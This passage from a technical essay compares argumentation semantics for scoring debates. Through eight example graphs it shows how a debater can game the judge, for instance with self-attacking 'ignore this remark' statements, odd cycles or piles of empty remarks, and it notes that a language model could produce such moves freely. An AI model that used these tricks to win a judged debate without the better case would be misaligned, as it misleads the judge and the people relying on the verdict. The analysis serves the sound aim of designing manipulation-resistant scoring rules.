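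Kampik presents this graph as an example of kettle logic, but it doesn't strictly meet his definition because he lists no attack between c and d. Adding an attack from d to c would fix this without making t any safer.

In Graph 5, Alice objects that the user can't get from the airport to the hotel (a). Bob answers that there is a shuttle (b) and that there are taxis (c), and either answer is enough to protect t. Alice then says that the user will land at night, when the shuttle doesn't run (d), and that the user will land by day, when taxis can't enter the airport (e). The judge must record that d defeats b, that e defeats c, and that d and e contradict each other. Either d or e alone would leave Bob one answer, but together they leave both answers undecided under grounded semantics, the rule that Kampik designed this example for. By common sense Bob is right, because the user can't land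 both at night and by day, so one way to reach the hotel will be open.

In Graph 6, common sense supports Alice. Nobody has settled whether the trip will be in July (a) or January (b), and so far t is accepted either way. Alice says both that the trip will be in January, when it rains in Bali (c), and that it will be in July, when Bali is overcrowded (d). Her two statements contradict each other, and each contradicts one of the possible dates, which gives a ring of four mutual attacks. If the judge also agrees that rain and crowds each defeat the case for Bali, t fails whichever month the user chooses.

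Either objection alone would have left one month in which t was still accepted, so under preferred semantics Graph 6 meets the definition of rejection kettle logic. But Alice has a reasonable point, which she could have made consistently by saying both months have a serious drawback. A designer who banned everything fitting Kampik's definition would sometimes penalize debaters for phrasing a reasonable point badly.

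### Self-attacks that leave the target alone

In Graph 7, Alice says something like "This remark is false." The judge only has to record that the remark attacks itself. It has no connection with t or any other argument, which makes it the easiest of the eight moves. It can matter only under a rule that depends on the whole graph, such as stable semantics, which requires an extension to defeat every argument outside it. No extension can contain or defeat Alice's remark, so the graph has no stable extension.

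In Graph 8, Alice uses a similar remark to favour her own claim. At first Bob's claim (t) stands alone. Alice claims that Alaska is the better choice (b), so b and t attack each other. She then adds, "Assuming that Alaska is not the better choice, ignore this remark" (z). Because z is an instruction to ignore z, it attacks itself. b contradicts z's assumption, so b attacks z. z doesn't attack b in return, because it only assumes that b is false and gives no reason to think so. Bob's claim agrees with that assumption, so t doesn't attack z.

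If the judge grants all this, accepting b settles the status of every argument in the graph, while accepting t leaves z undecided. A rule that prefers extensions with fewer undecided arguments will favour b, although z gives no reason to visit Alaska. This requires a more literal judge than the other graphs do, since most people would probably dismiss the remark as nonsense before recording any attacks.

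### Replies that break the cycle

Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex (2014), in *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, studied the effect of adding one argument to an attack graph. They call the change "destructive" if the graph had at least one non-empty extension before and has no non-empty extension afterwards. They call it "decisive" if it leaves exactly one non-empty extension where there had been several, none or only the empty one. Alice's second statement in Graph 3 is destructive, and Bob wants a decisive reply. His reply, u, is an argument that nothing attacks, and it can be decisive only if it attacks the right member of the cycle.

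- If u attacks b, then b is rejected and t is accepted.
- If u attacks c, then c is rejected, a is accepted, b is rejected and t is accepted.
- If u attacks a, then a is rejected, b is accepted and t is rejected.

In a simple ring like this one, Bob can count the attacks along the shortest path from u to t. If the number is even, t is restored, and if it is odd, t is defeated. Withdrawing a, his own statement that is now part of the cycle, would be a mistake because nothing would then attack b, and t would be rejected.

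In Graph 1, pointing out that Alice's sentence defeats itself doesn't help Bob, because the graph already contains that attack. He needs a separate reason to reject the sentence, such as that Alice has given no evidence against his sources.

But Alice said that nothing in the debate can be trusted, and Bob's reply is part of the debate. If the judge takes her literally, s attacks u as well. Every argument then has an attacker, so grounded semantics accepts none of them. Preferred semantics still accepts u and t, since u defends itself and s can't belong to any extension. Under grounded semantics, Bob needs something that Alice's sentence doesn't cover, such as a document that the judge reads for itself. Alice's closing sentence in the original holiday debate was easier to answer, because it attacked only Bob's recommendation and itself.

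In Graph 2, Bob might add that a friend got a passport in ten days. This contradicts Alice's claim that it takes six weeks, so the two claims attack each other, and t remains undecided under grounded semantics. Ten more such stories would make no difference, because the number of arguments supporting a side doesn't affect the verdict under these rules.

An undercutting reply works better. Suppose Bob replies that Alice's six-week figure comes from the page about postal applications, which doesn't apply to expedited service. Alice's claim about six weeks gives no reason to doubt this, so it doesn't attack Bob's reply in return. Grounded semantics accepts Bob's reply first, then rejects x, and then accepts both c and t.

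That lasts only until Alice disputes the new reply. Suppose she says the figure came from the page about expedited service, which contradicts Bob's statement. If the judge has no reason to believe one over the other, the two statements form a new cycle and t is undecided again. Bob then needs a reply that Alice can't plausibly contradict, such as the page itself.

A reply can sometimes work even if it is rejected. In one of Cayrol and colleagues' examples, preferred semantics allows either A or B until someone adds a new argument that attacks A and is attacked by B. The only preferred extension is then {B}, because A can't defend itself against the new argument. Only B defeats that argument, and A and B can't be accepted together. In Graph 2, Bob could use this to settle the conflict in favour of c by adding a bad objection to x that c itself refutes. An honest debater can therefore exploit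 the structure of the graph too, at least under preferred semantics.

The other graphs need replies in different places. In Graph 4, Bob can answer c or d, but defeating b would let d defeat a, and t would then be defeated. In Graph 5, he can leave the cycle alone and attack a directly by saying that either the shuttle or a taxi will be available whenever the user lands. In Graph 6, he has to answer both the rain objection and the crowds objection, since answering one saves t in only one of the two months. In Graph 7, an unattacked reply to z removes the problem. In Graph 8, such a reply only restores the tie between Bali and Alaska, and Bob still needs an argument against b.

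All of these replies require another turn, so Bob can't answer if Alice makes her move in the last statement of the debate.

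## Verdicts under grounded, preferred, stable and semi-stable scoring

If Alice makes her move on the last turn, Bob can't reply, so the attacks are fixed and the result depends on which semantics the designer chose. None of the eight graphs gets the same verdict under all four semantics (grounded, preferred, stable and semi-stable), and a sentence that gets Alice a draw under one can win her the debate under another.

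### Four ways to choose among reasonable positions

All four rules start from the complete extensions, which represent the positions a reasonable person could take on the whole debate. The rules differ in which positions they keep.

- Grounded semantics keeps the position that leaves the most undecided.
- Preferred semantics keeps the positions that accept as much as possible. A preferred extension is a complete extension that doesn't lie inside a larger one.
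- Stable semantics keeps the positions that leave nothing undecided, since a stable extension attacks every argument outside it.
- Semi-stable semantics keeps the positions that leave as little undecided as possible. Its definition uses the range of an extension, which consists of the extension's members and everything they attack. A semi-stable extension is a complete extension whose range doesn't lie inside the larger range of another complete extension.

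These comparisons are based on whether one set contains another, so a preferred extension with two arguments can exist alongside one with ten, as long as the larger one doesn't contain the smaller.

Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne prove in *Semi-Stable Semantics* that every stable extension is semi-stable and every semi-stable extension is preferred. The range of a stable extension is the whole graph, so no range can be larger. If a semi-stable extension lay inside a larger complete extension, the larger one would accept more arguments and attack at least as many, so its range would also be larger. The definition of a semi-stable extension rules this out.

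The grounded extension lies inside every complete extension, so any argument that grounded semantics accepts belongs to every preferred, stable and semi-stable extension, and any argument it rejects is rejected in all of them. The other three semantics can only settle what grounded semantics leaves undecided, except that stable semantics sometimes gives no extension. The verdicts on t after Alice's move are as follows.

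| Graph | Grounded | Preferred | Stable | Semi-stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | undecided | undecided | no extension | undecided |
| 2 | undecided | split | split | split |
| 3 | undecided | undecided | no extension | undecided |
| 4 | undecided | undecided | no extension | undecided |
| 5 | undecided | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| 6 | undecided | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| 7 | accepted | accepted | no extension | accepted |
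| 8 | undecided | split | rejected | rejected |

A reader can check these verdicts by hand. The reader supposes that one argument in a cycle is accepted and follows the consequences around the graph, discarding the supposition if they lead to a contradiction. The reader then does the same for the other arguments in the cycle, and finally tries leaving the whole cycle undecided.

### Grounded semantics stalls on a single open conflict

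In Graphs 1 to 6 and Graph 8, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded procedure stops at its first step and leaves everything undecided. In Graph 7, z attacks only itself, so the procedure runs as it did before Alice spoke and accepts t.

A real debate would contain some arguments that nobody has attacked, but they help Bob only if they lead to an argument that breaks the cycle. Suppose Bob has made thirty good points about Bali, and the only open question is whether a passport takes two weeks or six. If the six-week claim would defeat t, and the two claims attack each other as in Graph 2, t is undecided, and the thirty points don't change that.

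Graph 5 is the clearest case of too much caution. Alice has said that the user will land at night, when the shuttle doesn't run (d), and also by day, when taxis can't enter the airport (e). If d is accepted, b (the shuttle) and e are rejected. Since e was the only attacker of c (the taxis), c is accepted, so a (the objection that the user can't reach the hotel) is rejected and t is accepted. Accepting e instead gives the same result, with the shuttle in place of the taxis. The preferred extensions are {c, d, t} and {b, e, t}. Both are also stable and semi-stable, and both contain t.

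Baroni and colleagues call this pattern "floating" acceptance. Every position includes t, but the argument that defends it differs between positions. Grounded semantics doesn't allow this reasoning by cases, because t can be accepted only after b or c, and neither is accepted.

Ideal semantics, which also returns a single extension but can accept slightly more than grounded semantics, leaves t undecided in Graph 5 too. Baroni and colleagues explain it as a meeting in which someone represents each preferred extension. The participants provisionally accept or reject whatever they all agree on, then withdraw any verdict that the others don't justify. In Graph 5 they all accept t and reject a, but they disagree on b and c. That leaves no accepted attacker of a, so they must make a undecided, and then t as well. A designer who wants Bob to win Graph 5 therefore needs a rule that compares whole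 extensions, such as accepting t if it belongs to every preferred extension.

### Preferred semantics distinguishes dilemmas from paradoxes

In Graph 2, the preferred extensions are {c, t} and {x}, so the verdict is split. Preferred semantics has no rule for choosing between the two extensions. If the designer has the judge pick one at random, Alice goes from a certain loss to an even chance of winning.

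Graph 6 looks similar, but both of its outcomes favour Alice. If the trip is in July (a), b and c are rejected because both say it is in January. Nothing then defeats Alice's point about the crowds in July (d), so d is accepted and t is rejected. If the trip is in January (b), a and d are rejected, her point about the rain (c) is accepted, and t is rejected again. The preferred extensions are {a, d} and {b, c}, and both are stable and semi-stable.

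No other position could include t. Accepting t would require rejecting both c and d. Arguments c and d attack each other, and their only other attackers are a and b, respectively. Rejecting both would therefore require accepting a and b together, which is impossible because a and b attack each other.

Grounded semantics gives Graphs 5 and 6 the same verdict, although Bob has the better case in one and Alice in the other. Under preferred semantics, the debater with the better case wins in both graphs, which is a good reason to use it despite the split verdict in Graph 2.

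Preferred semantics does no better than grounded semantics on odd cycles. In Graphs 1, 3 and 4, the empty set is the only complete extension, so it is also the only preferred one. Bench-Capon defends this behaviour, but he concedes that his intuitions come mostly from legal argument and that Pollock and others reasonably had different ones.

In the three graphs without an odd cycle (2, 5 and 6), the preferred and stable extensions are the same. A designer might want to check in advance whether the two rules agree on a particular graph. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (2026) notes that this problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that most researchers believe is harder than NP. The difficulty matters for very large graphs, but a debate with 20 arguments has only about a million possible sets of arguments, and a computer can check them all.

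### One irrelevant remark can leave stable semantics with no verdict

Graph 1 has no stable extension, because no extension can contain or attack s. Graphs 3 and 4 have none either, because nothing breaks their three-argument attack cycles.

In Graph 7, an irrelevant remark has the same effect. The original passport exchange, c → x → t, has one stable extension, {c, t}, and Bob wins. Once the judge adds z → z, the graph has no stable extension, and even c, which nobody disputes, loses its status. Caminada uses this graph to illustrate the problem in an earlier paper, also called *Semi-Stable Semantics*.

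In another of Caminada's examples, the self-attacking argument attacks an argument that is already defeated. Suppose Alice attacks her own failed passport objection, x, with a self-defeating remark, s, so that s → s and s → x. Grounded, preferred and semi-stable semantics still accept c and t, because c defeats x anyway. Stable semantics again has no extension.

Caminada and colleagues compare this to a computer on which one faulty program crashes the whole operating system. They call a rule crash resistant if no graph determines the outcome regardless of which unrelated graph is added to it. In their medical example, a system reasons about two patients who have nothing in common, and a contradiction in one patient's file should not affect the other's diagnosis. Similarly, if a judge scored many debates in one shared graph, a single remark could remove the verdicts from all of them.

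Stable semantics suits logic programming, where it remains popular. A programmer writes down the conditions of a problem, and each stable extension corresponds to a solution. If the conditions can't all hold, the program should return no solution. Caminada and colleagues point out that this assumes someone has described the problem completely and correctly. But in a debate, the losing side writes part of the description. *The Principle-Based Approach to Abstract Argumentation Semantics* advises against stable semantics wherever having at least one extension is important.

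A designer who uses stable scoring anyway must say what happens when there are no stable extensions, because the usual definitions give strange results. If Bob wins whenever t belongs to every stable extension, he wins automatically when there are none, because no extension leaves t out. Alice's remark would then make him win, and a dishonest Bob with a losing claim could make the remark himself. If Bob wins only when t belongs to at least one stable extension, he loses when there are none.

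Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, lists seven conditions that the defender of a claim might need to meet. With no extensions, three hold automatically if read literally:

- every extension accepts the claim;
- no extension rejects it;
- at least twice as many extensions accept it as don't.

The other four conditions fail, including the one that requires more extensions to accept the claim than not. A claim could therefore win a two-thirds majority without winning a simple majority when both counts are zero, because zero is at least twice zero but not more than zero.

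### Semi-stable semantics prevents the collapse

Caminada proposed semi-stable semantics in 2006 to keep the verdicts of stable semantics where they exist and give a sensible answer where they don't. Bart Verheij had published an equivalent rule ten years earlier, but it had attracted little attention.

Every finite graph has at least one semi-stable extension. Its grounded extension is complete, so it has at least one complete extension. Because it has only finitely many, at least one of them has a range that no other complete extension's range strictly contains. If the graph has a stable extension, the semi-stable extensions are exactly the stable ones, because a stable extension's range includes every argument, and any extension that leaves an argument undecided has a smaller range.

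In Graphs 1, 3 and 4, the empty set is again the only candidate, so t is undecided. These moves still get Alice an undecided verdict, but they no longer leave the rest of the debate without verdicts. In Graph 7, z is undecided in every complete extension, so it doesn't affect which range is largest, and t is accepted.

The same reasoning applies to any two parts of a graph with no attacks between them. The range of a combined extension is the union of its ranges in the two parts, so the two ranges can be maximised separately. Semi-stable semantics therefore satisfies non-interference, as Caminada and colleagues prove, and this protects Bob from any remark unconnected to the rest of the debate.

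Computing the verdict takes more work under semi-stable semantics than under grounded semantics, which has fast algorithms. Deciding whether an argument belongs to at least one semi-stable extension is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and Σ₂ᵖ is another class that most researchers believe is harder than NP. The extra computation shouldn't matter in a short debate, as with the difference between stable and preferred semantics.

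### How an empty remark wins Graph 8

Alice can exploit a serious weakness in semi-stable semantics by giving her remark one connection to the debate. Suppose Bob claims that Bali is the better choice (t), Alice claims that Alaska is (b), and neither has given the judge a reason to prefer their claim. The two claims attack each other (t ↔ b). Preferred, stable and semi-stable semantics all return {t} and {b}, so the debaters are tied. Grounded semantics leaves both claims undecided.

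Alice then adds the self-attacking remark z. The new attacks are b → z and z → z, and the graph has three complete extensions.

| Complete extension | Accepted | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | none | t, b, z |
| {t} | t | b | z |
| {b} | b | t, z | none |

In the second row, accepting t means rejecting b. The only remaining attack on z is its own, so z is undecided. In the third row, b defeats z, so z is no longer undecided.

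Each rule now picks from the same three rows.

- Grounded semantics picks ∅, and t is undecided, as it was before.
- Preferred semantics picks {t} and {b}, because neither contains the other. The verdict is still split.
- Stable semantics picks only {b}, because {t} doesn't attack z.
- Semi-stable semantics also picks only {b}. The range of {t} is {t, b}, which lies inside {t, b, z}, the range of {b}.

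Under the last two rules Alice wins outright. Her remark only creates a puzzle that accepting Alaska solves and accepting Bali doesn't.

If Bob had another turn, he could copy Alice's trick by adding y, "Assuming that Bali is not the better choice, ignore this remark," so that t → y and y → y. Then {t} would have the range {t, b, y} and {b} would have the range {t, b, z}. Neither range contains the other, so semi-stable semantics would return both extensions and neither debater would have an advantage. Alice would gain nothing by adding ten more remarks like z, because the number of arguments in a range doesn't matter. Under stable semantics, though, the graph would have no extension after Bob's reply, since {t} doesn't attack z and {b} doesn't attack y.

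A ban on self-attacking statements wouldn't be enough to stop this, because Caminada's version of the example replaces z with a ring of three statements. Its attacks are t ↔ b, b → c, c → d, d → e and e → c. Accepting b defeats t and c, which leaves d standing, and d defeats e. Every statement is then either accepted or rejected, so {b, d} is stable. Accepting t defeats b but leaves c, d and e undecided. {b, d} is therefore the only stable and semi-stable extension, and Alice wins again. This version is much harder to build, because she needs three statements that defeat one another in a circle, one of which her claim about Alaska also refutes.

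### Directionality

Intuitively, z shouldn't affect the choice between Bali and Alaska, because it attacks neither. *On principle-based evaluation of extension-based argumentation semantics* (Baroni and Giacomin, 2007) turns this intuition into a criterion called directionality, which requires an argument's status to depend only on the arguments that attack it, directly or through a chain of attacks.

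To state this exactly, call a set U of arguments unattacked if no argument outside U attacks a member of U. Write F for the whole graph, F|U for the part of it inside U, and σ(F) for the extensions that a semantics σ returns. The semantics satisfies directionality if, for every graph F and every unattacked set U,

σ(F|U) = {E ∩ U : E ∈ σ(F)}.

In other words, a judge who deletes everything outside U should get the same possible positions on U as before.

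In Graph 8, {t, b} is an unattacked set. On its own, it has the stable extensions {t} and {b}, but in the full graph the only stable extension is {b}. Deleting z changes the answer, so stable semantics violates directionality, and semi-stable semantics violates it for the same reason. Baroni and Giacomin showed that grounded and preferred semantics satisfy directionality.

Non-interference doesn't help Bob here because it covers only unconnected arguments. Caminada counts one argument as relevant to another if a path of attacks joins them, whichever way the attacks point. Such a path joins z to t through b, so z counts as relevant to t even though no chain of attacks leads from z to t.

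No repair could have avoided the problem while keeping every verdict of stable semantics. Any rule that returns the stable extensions whenever they exist must return {t} and {b} for the pair alone but only {b} for Graph 8, which violates directionality. A designer therefore has to give up either directionality or some verdicts of stable semantics, and in a debate the verdicts are easier to give up.

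*SCF2* (2019) also supports directionality, arguing that it is desirable in any semantics meant to match what people would consider a rational verdict. *SCC-recursiveness in infinite argumentation (extended version)* (2025) treats it as a core requirement for CF2 and a related rule, but shows that both can violate it in infinite graphs. Real debates always have finite graphs, so this result does not apply to them.

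### Preferred semantics can be tilted too

Directionality protects t from remarks that don't attack it, directly or indirectly, but not from bad arguments that do. In Bench-Capon's example, five people accuse one another of lying in a circle. One of them, John, says he was born in Colchester. Lesley, who is outside the circle, says he wasn't. The two claims attack each other, but John's claim also has an attacker inside the circle. Nobody can defend it against that attacker, so preferred semantics accepts Lesley's claim outright. With four people in the circle, the verdict would be split.

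Bench-Capon considers this the right result, because the quarrel casts doubt on John's word but not on Lesley's. In a competitive debate, the same pattern would give Alice a way to win. Her closing sentence in the original holiday debate, s, attacks itself and t, but not her own claim about Alaska, b. The graph is t ↔ b, s → s and s → t. No admissible set can contain t, because nothing can defend it against s. The only attacker of b is t, and b attacks it back. The only preferred extension is therefore {b}, and t is rejected.

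Under preferred semantics, the sentence that earned Alice an undecided verdict in Graph 1 now wins her the debate, because she has also made a claim of her own. Semi-stable semantics gives the same result, stable semantics has no extension, and grounded semantics leaves t undecided. The trick works only if the judge agrees that s attacks t and that Bob has no better case against Alaska than Alice has against Bali. If Bob had made an unanswered objection to Alaska, b would be rejected, and t would be undecided under preferred semantics. The same objection would save t in Graph 8 under semi-stable semantics.

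### The incentive each rule creates

Under grounded semantics, Alice can only get an undecided verdict from a cycle. To get t rejected, she needs an accepted attacker, and the defence of every accepted argument must lead back to unattacked arguments, which a cycle doesn't contain. If she has no accepted attacker, her best plan is to find one contradiction that matters to t and leave it unresolved. Her gain depends on how the designer scores an undecided verdict.

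Under stable semantics, the debater can void the debate with one irrelevant remark. If a void debate counts against her, she can use Graph 8 to tilt the choice instead. Under semi-stable semantics, she can no longer void the debate but can still tilt the choice, so she gains by keeping a rival claim viable and attaching a puzzle that only that claim resolves.

Under preferred semantics, an ordinary contradiction gives a split verdict, but she wins if she creates a dilemma in which both outcomes defeat t. She may deserve that win, as in Graph 6, but not when she gets it by combining a rival claim with a self-defeating attack on Bob's claim.

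Maher studied a game in which one player tries to get a claim accepted and the opponent tries to "spoil" this, each drawing on a private stock of arguments. Even under grounded semantics, deciding whether the opponent has a set of arguments that would spoil the claim is NP-complete. Under stable semantics, keeping the claim out of at least one extension is also NP-complete, while keeping it out of all of them is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. These results suggest that finding a good spoiling move is very hard in the worst case. But they apply to a fixed stock of arguments, whereas a language model can write new ones. If the judge records the attacks as intended, the one-sentence moves in Graphs 1 and 7 require no search.

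## Verdicts under CF2, stage, weakly admissible and numerical scoring

Under the four rules covered so far, Bob can't win Graph 1 because nothing defends his claim against Alice's self-attacking sentence. Dung discussed this problem at the end of his 1995 paper, in a remark that Baumann, Brewka and Ulbricht (2020) quote in *Revisiting the Foundations of Abstract Argumentation*. He described a graph with the same shape, in which A attacks both itself and B, and wrote that one can argue that "since A defeats itself, B should be acceptable", but he left the matter to future research. Several later rules accept B and so let Bob win Graph 1, but none of them makes his claim safe in all eight graphs.

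### CF2 picks a side in every cycle

CF2 semantics, which Baroni, Giacomin and Guida introduced in 2005, evaluates the graph step by step and doesn't require an extension to defend its members.

1. Divide the graph into strongly connected components. Two arguments belong to the same component if a chain of attacks leads from each to the other. An argument that shares no cycle with another argument is a component by itself.
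2. Take a component that nothing outside it attacks. Choose a maximal conflict-free set from it, meaning one that can't take in another argument without creating a conflict.
3. Delete every argument in the later components that the chosen arguments attack. Divide what is left into components again, and continue until no component remains.

Each possible series of choices produces one extension. Kampik defines this formally. For a component S and a set E, let UP(S, E) be the set of arguments in S that no member of E outside S attacks. If the whole graph is a single component, its CF2 extensions are its maximal conflict-free sets. Otherwise, E is a CF2 extension exactly when, for every component S, E ∩ S is a CF2 extension of the graph restricted to UP(S, E).

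In Graph 1, s is a component by itself. Its only conflict-free subset is the empty set, so the procedure selects no argument from it, and t is accepted.

In Graph 3, the guidebook (a), the blog (b) and the forum (c) form a component, and the procedure may choose any one of them. Only the blog attacks t, so the extensions are {a, t}, {c, t} and {b}, and t belongs to two of the three. In Graph 4, only the guidebook defeats the report of closed beaches (c), so t stands if the procedure picks the guidebook. If it picks either of the other two members of the cycle, the report stands and t falls, so t belongs to only one of the three extensions.

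CF2 therefore treats a ring of three much as other rules treat a ring of two. The paradox becomes a choice among three positions, so Alice gets a split verdict instead of an undecided one. However, some of these positions are hard to defend. In {c, t}, for example, Bob's claim stands even though no accepted argument defeats the blog's report against it.

In the other graphs, CF2 agrees with preferred semantics. It accepts t in Graphs 5 and 7, rejects it in Graph 6, and splits in Graphs 2 and 8. The remark z in Graph 8 has no effect because the choice between Bali and Alaska comes first in the procedure.

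CF2 has a weakness on longer even rings. Suppose six statements each attack the next, and the sixth attacks the first. Preferred semantics accepts either the odd-numbered statements or the even-numbered ones. CF2 also allows {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}, because adding a third statement to any of these pairs would create a conflict. Now suppose Alice has an objection x to t, and statements 2 and 3 both defeat x. Under preferred semantics, one of the two is always accepted, so t is safe. Under CF2, the position {1, 4} contains neither, so x stands in that position and the verdict on t is split. A variant called stage2 avoids this by selecting more strictly within each component, and it gives the same verdicts as CF2 on all eight graphs.

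### Stage semantics can revive a refuted objection

Stage2 borrows its selection method from stage semantics, an older rule that is applied to the whole graph at once. A stage extension is a conflict-free set whose range (its members and everything they attack) is not strictly contained in the range of any other conflict-free set. Semi-stable semantics uses the same comparison, but only among complete extensions.

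If a graph has stable extensions, its stage extensions are the same sets, as in Graphs 2, 5, 6 and 8. Stage semantics therefore rejects t in Graph 8, for the same bad reason as stable and semi-stable semantics. In Graph 1, {t} has the largest range, so Bob wins. In Graphs 3 and 4, stage semantics returns the same three extensions as CF2.

Dropping the requirement of completeness has a worse effect, which none of the eight graphs shows. In the original passport exchange, c → x → t, Bob has answered the objection and Alice has no reply. Alice adds, "Assuming that the passport will arrive in time, ignore this remark" (z). The remark attacks itself, and her failed objection x contradicts its assumption, so the new attacks are z → z and x → z. The range of {c, t} is {c, t, x}, and the range of {x} is {x, t, z}. Neither range contains the other, so {x} is a stage extension alongside {c, t}, even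 though c defeats x and nothing attacks c. Alice had lost the debate, but adding an empty remark gives her a split verdict. Preferred, semi-stable, CF2 and stage2 semantics all still accept t here, so stage semantics is a poor choice for an adversarial debate.

### Weak admissibility ignores attackers that defeat themselves

Baumann and colleagues still require a position to defend itself, but only against attackers that have some chance of being accepted. They describe a self-attacking argument as a kind of zombie that is present but harmless.

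Weak admissibility is defined recursively. For a set E, the reduct Fᴱ is what remains of the graph F after removing E and everything E attacks. E is weakly admissible in F if it is conflict-free and no attacker of E belongs to a weakly admissible set of Fᴱ. To test a set, the judge may have to test others in successively smaller graphs, but this always ends if F is finite. The maximal weakly admissible sets are the weakly preferred extensions.

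In Graph 1, the reduct for {t} contains only s. No conflict-free set contains s, so {t} is weakly admissible and Bob wins. In Graph 3, the reduct for {t} is the ring of three. To test {a}, the judge removes a and the statement it attacks, b. This leaves c unattacked, so c defeats a. {b} and {c} fail in the same way. No member of the ring is weakly admissible, so t needs no defence against b, and {t} is the only weakly preferred extension.

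Baumann and colleagues also proved that deleting all self-attacking arguments never changes the weakly admissible sets. Graph 7 is therefore harmless, and Graph 8 is again a tie between Bali and Alaska. Under preferred semantics, Alice won the debate by combining a rival claim with a self-defeating attack on Bob's claim. Under weak admissibility, the same move only gets her a tie, because the self-attacking argument can be deleted. The result is also a tie under CF2 and stage semantics.

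In Graph 4, the rule dismisses the whole ring of three, including the guidebook (a), Bob's only defence against the report of closed beaches (c). Nothing credible then attacks c, so {c} is the only weakly preferred extension and t is rejected. Under grounded or preferred semantics, Alice would have got only an undecided verdict. A losing debater who knows the judge uses weak admissibility should therefore build the cycle around her opponent's defence rather than her own attack.

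This protection also depends on the graph recording only attacks. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) extends the rule to graphs that also record support. A self-attacking assumption still doesn't harm whatever it attacks, but it now compromises any assumption that supports it. Alice might then do better to argue that Bob's claim supports her paradox than to use the paradox to attack his claim.

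### Rules that compare positions in pairs

Another line of work began when Bodanza and Tohmé proposed sustainable and tolerant semantics in *Two approaches to the problems of self-attacking arguments and general odd-length cycles* (2009). Both semantics judge a position against each set of arguments that might challenge it, and both accept at least everything that preferred semantics accepts.

Cogency is a later version of the idea. Bodanza (2025), in *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa*, defines one set as at least as cogent as another if it is admissible when the judge looks only at the arguments in the two sets. A set is cogent if no other set is strictly more cogent. In Graph 1, {t} is cogent because {s} isn't conflict-free and so can't be more cogent than {t}. In Graph 3, {b} is strictly more cogent than {t}, because b attacks t and t doesn't attack back.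 Bodanza used this graph to show that a largest weakly admissible set need not be cogent. Cogency therefore protects Bob from a single self-attacking sentence but not from a cycle of three sentences.

Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026), in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, turned the comparison into a game. The proponent starts with t, and the two sides then take turns adding arguments to their own sets. Neither side may withdraw an argument or contradict itself. After each move, the player's set must counterattack every attack on it from the other side's current set. Each move by the opponent must also include an attack that the proponent hasn't yet answered. The last player able to move wins, and t is tenable if the proponent can always either win or keep playing forever.

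The ban on self-contradiction works against Alice in most of the graphs. In Graph 1 she can't play s. In Graph 3 she plays b and Bob answers with a. To defeat a she would need c, but b attacks c, so she can't play both. In Graph 4 as drawn, she can play c and d together because neither attacks the other. Bob needs a to answer c and b to answer d, but a attacks b, so he loses. If the judge also recorded an attack from d to c, Alice could no longer play both, and t would be tenable.

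t is also tenable in Graph 6, where Alice had the better case. She said that it rains in Bali in January and that it is overcrowded in July. Bob may answer the first objection by saying that the trip will be in July, and the second by saying that it will be in January, since he never has to give both answers in the same game. This resembles the excuses of Freud's borrower, except that now the defender profits from them.

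Andrews and colleagues want this result, and their main example has nearly the same shape. Miss Scarlett says she was not at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard says he saw her leave the library by the west exit, and Mr Green says he saw her leave by the east exit at the same time. Mrs White testifies that Mustard was in the lounge with her and Professor Plum all evening. Plum testifies that Green was in the study with him and White. Scarlett can answer Mustard with White's testimony and Green with Plum's, and Andrews and colleagues see no reason why she should have to answer two incompatible accusations with one story. But White and Plum contradict each other, so accepting either one's testimony leaves one of the accusations unanswered. Preferred semantics therefore rejects Scarlett's claim.

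The two rules differ over the burden of proof. A claim is tenable if it can be maintained, a test that suits a defendant's claim better than a travel adviser's recommendation. The test also can't be used to choose between rival claims. In Graph 8, Bali and Alaska are both tenable because each claim counters the other's attack.

Deciding whether a set is tenable is PSPACE-complete, as it is for weak admissibility, but that matters little in a short debate.

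### Numerical scoring turns a stall into a markdown

Numerical rules, also called gradual semantics, give each argument a strength between 0 and 1. Each argument starts with a base strength, w, which reflects how plausible it is on its own, and the rule then adjusts it for attacks and supports. A common choice is the quadratic energy model, which Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, explains in detail. If E is the total strength of an argument's supporters minus the total strength of its attackers, its new strength is

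w + (1 − w) · h(E) − w · h(−E), where h(x) = x²/(1 + x²) for positive x and 0 otherwise.

When an argument has attackers with total strength A and no supporters, this simplifies to w/(1 + A²).

Suppose the judge gives Alice's self-attacking sentence a base strength of 0.5 and Bob's claim 0.8. The sentence first weakens itself to 0.5/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.4. It then attacks itself less strongly, so its strength rises to 0.43, falls to 0.42, and settles at about 0.424. The sentence also attacks Bob's claim, which falls to 0.8/(1 + 0.424²), or about 0.68.

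An ordinary unanswered objection with the same base strength would have lowered Bob's claim to 0.64, so the self-attacking sentence lowers it about three-quarters as much as a real objection would. Han and colleagues' method for debates accepts a claim if it finishes at 0.5 or above. Bob still wins by that standard, and Alice has gained nothing unless the size of the margin matters.

Two such sentences, each attacking itself and t, have a total strength of about 0.85 and lower t to 0.47, which changes the result. Alice has a reason to repeat herself because strengths add up here, whereas a second copy of an objection adds nothing under the rules that sort arguments into accepted and rejected. A sensible judge would give an empty remark a low base strength, but that only raises the number of remarks Alice needs. At a base strength of 0.1, eight are enough to bring t below 0.5.

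The starting value of t matters even more. In one setting that Han and colleagues tested, the main claim starts at a neutral 0.5. From there, one self-attacking sentence lowers an unsupported claim to 0.42 and wins the debate for Alice. Bob could cancel the attack with a supporting statement of equal strength, but the debate might then become a contest to produce more statements.

Some scoring rules count only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter of each argument, so extra copies of the same remark have no effect. In *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) compare several of these rules with rules that add strengths together.

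### When the numbers don't settle

In a graph without cycles, the calculation starts from arguments with no attackers or supporters and reaches every other argument in a fixed order. In a cycle, each argument's strength depends on the others, so the rule has to repeat the update until the numbers stop changing, which sometimes never happens.

The simplest example uses DF-QuAD, another common rule, which multiplies an attacked argument's base strength by 1 − s for each attacker of strength s. If the judge gives Alice's self-attacking sentence a base strength of 1, its strength alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Bob's claim then alternates between 0 and 0.8, so the verdict depends on which step the judge stops at.

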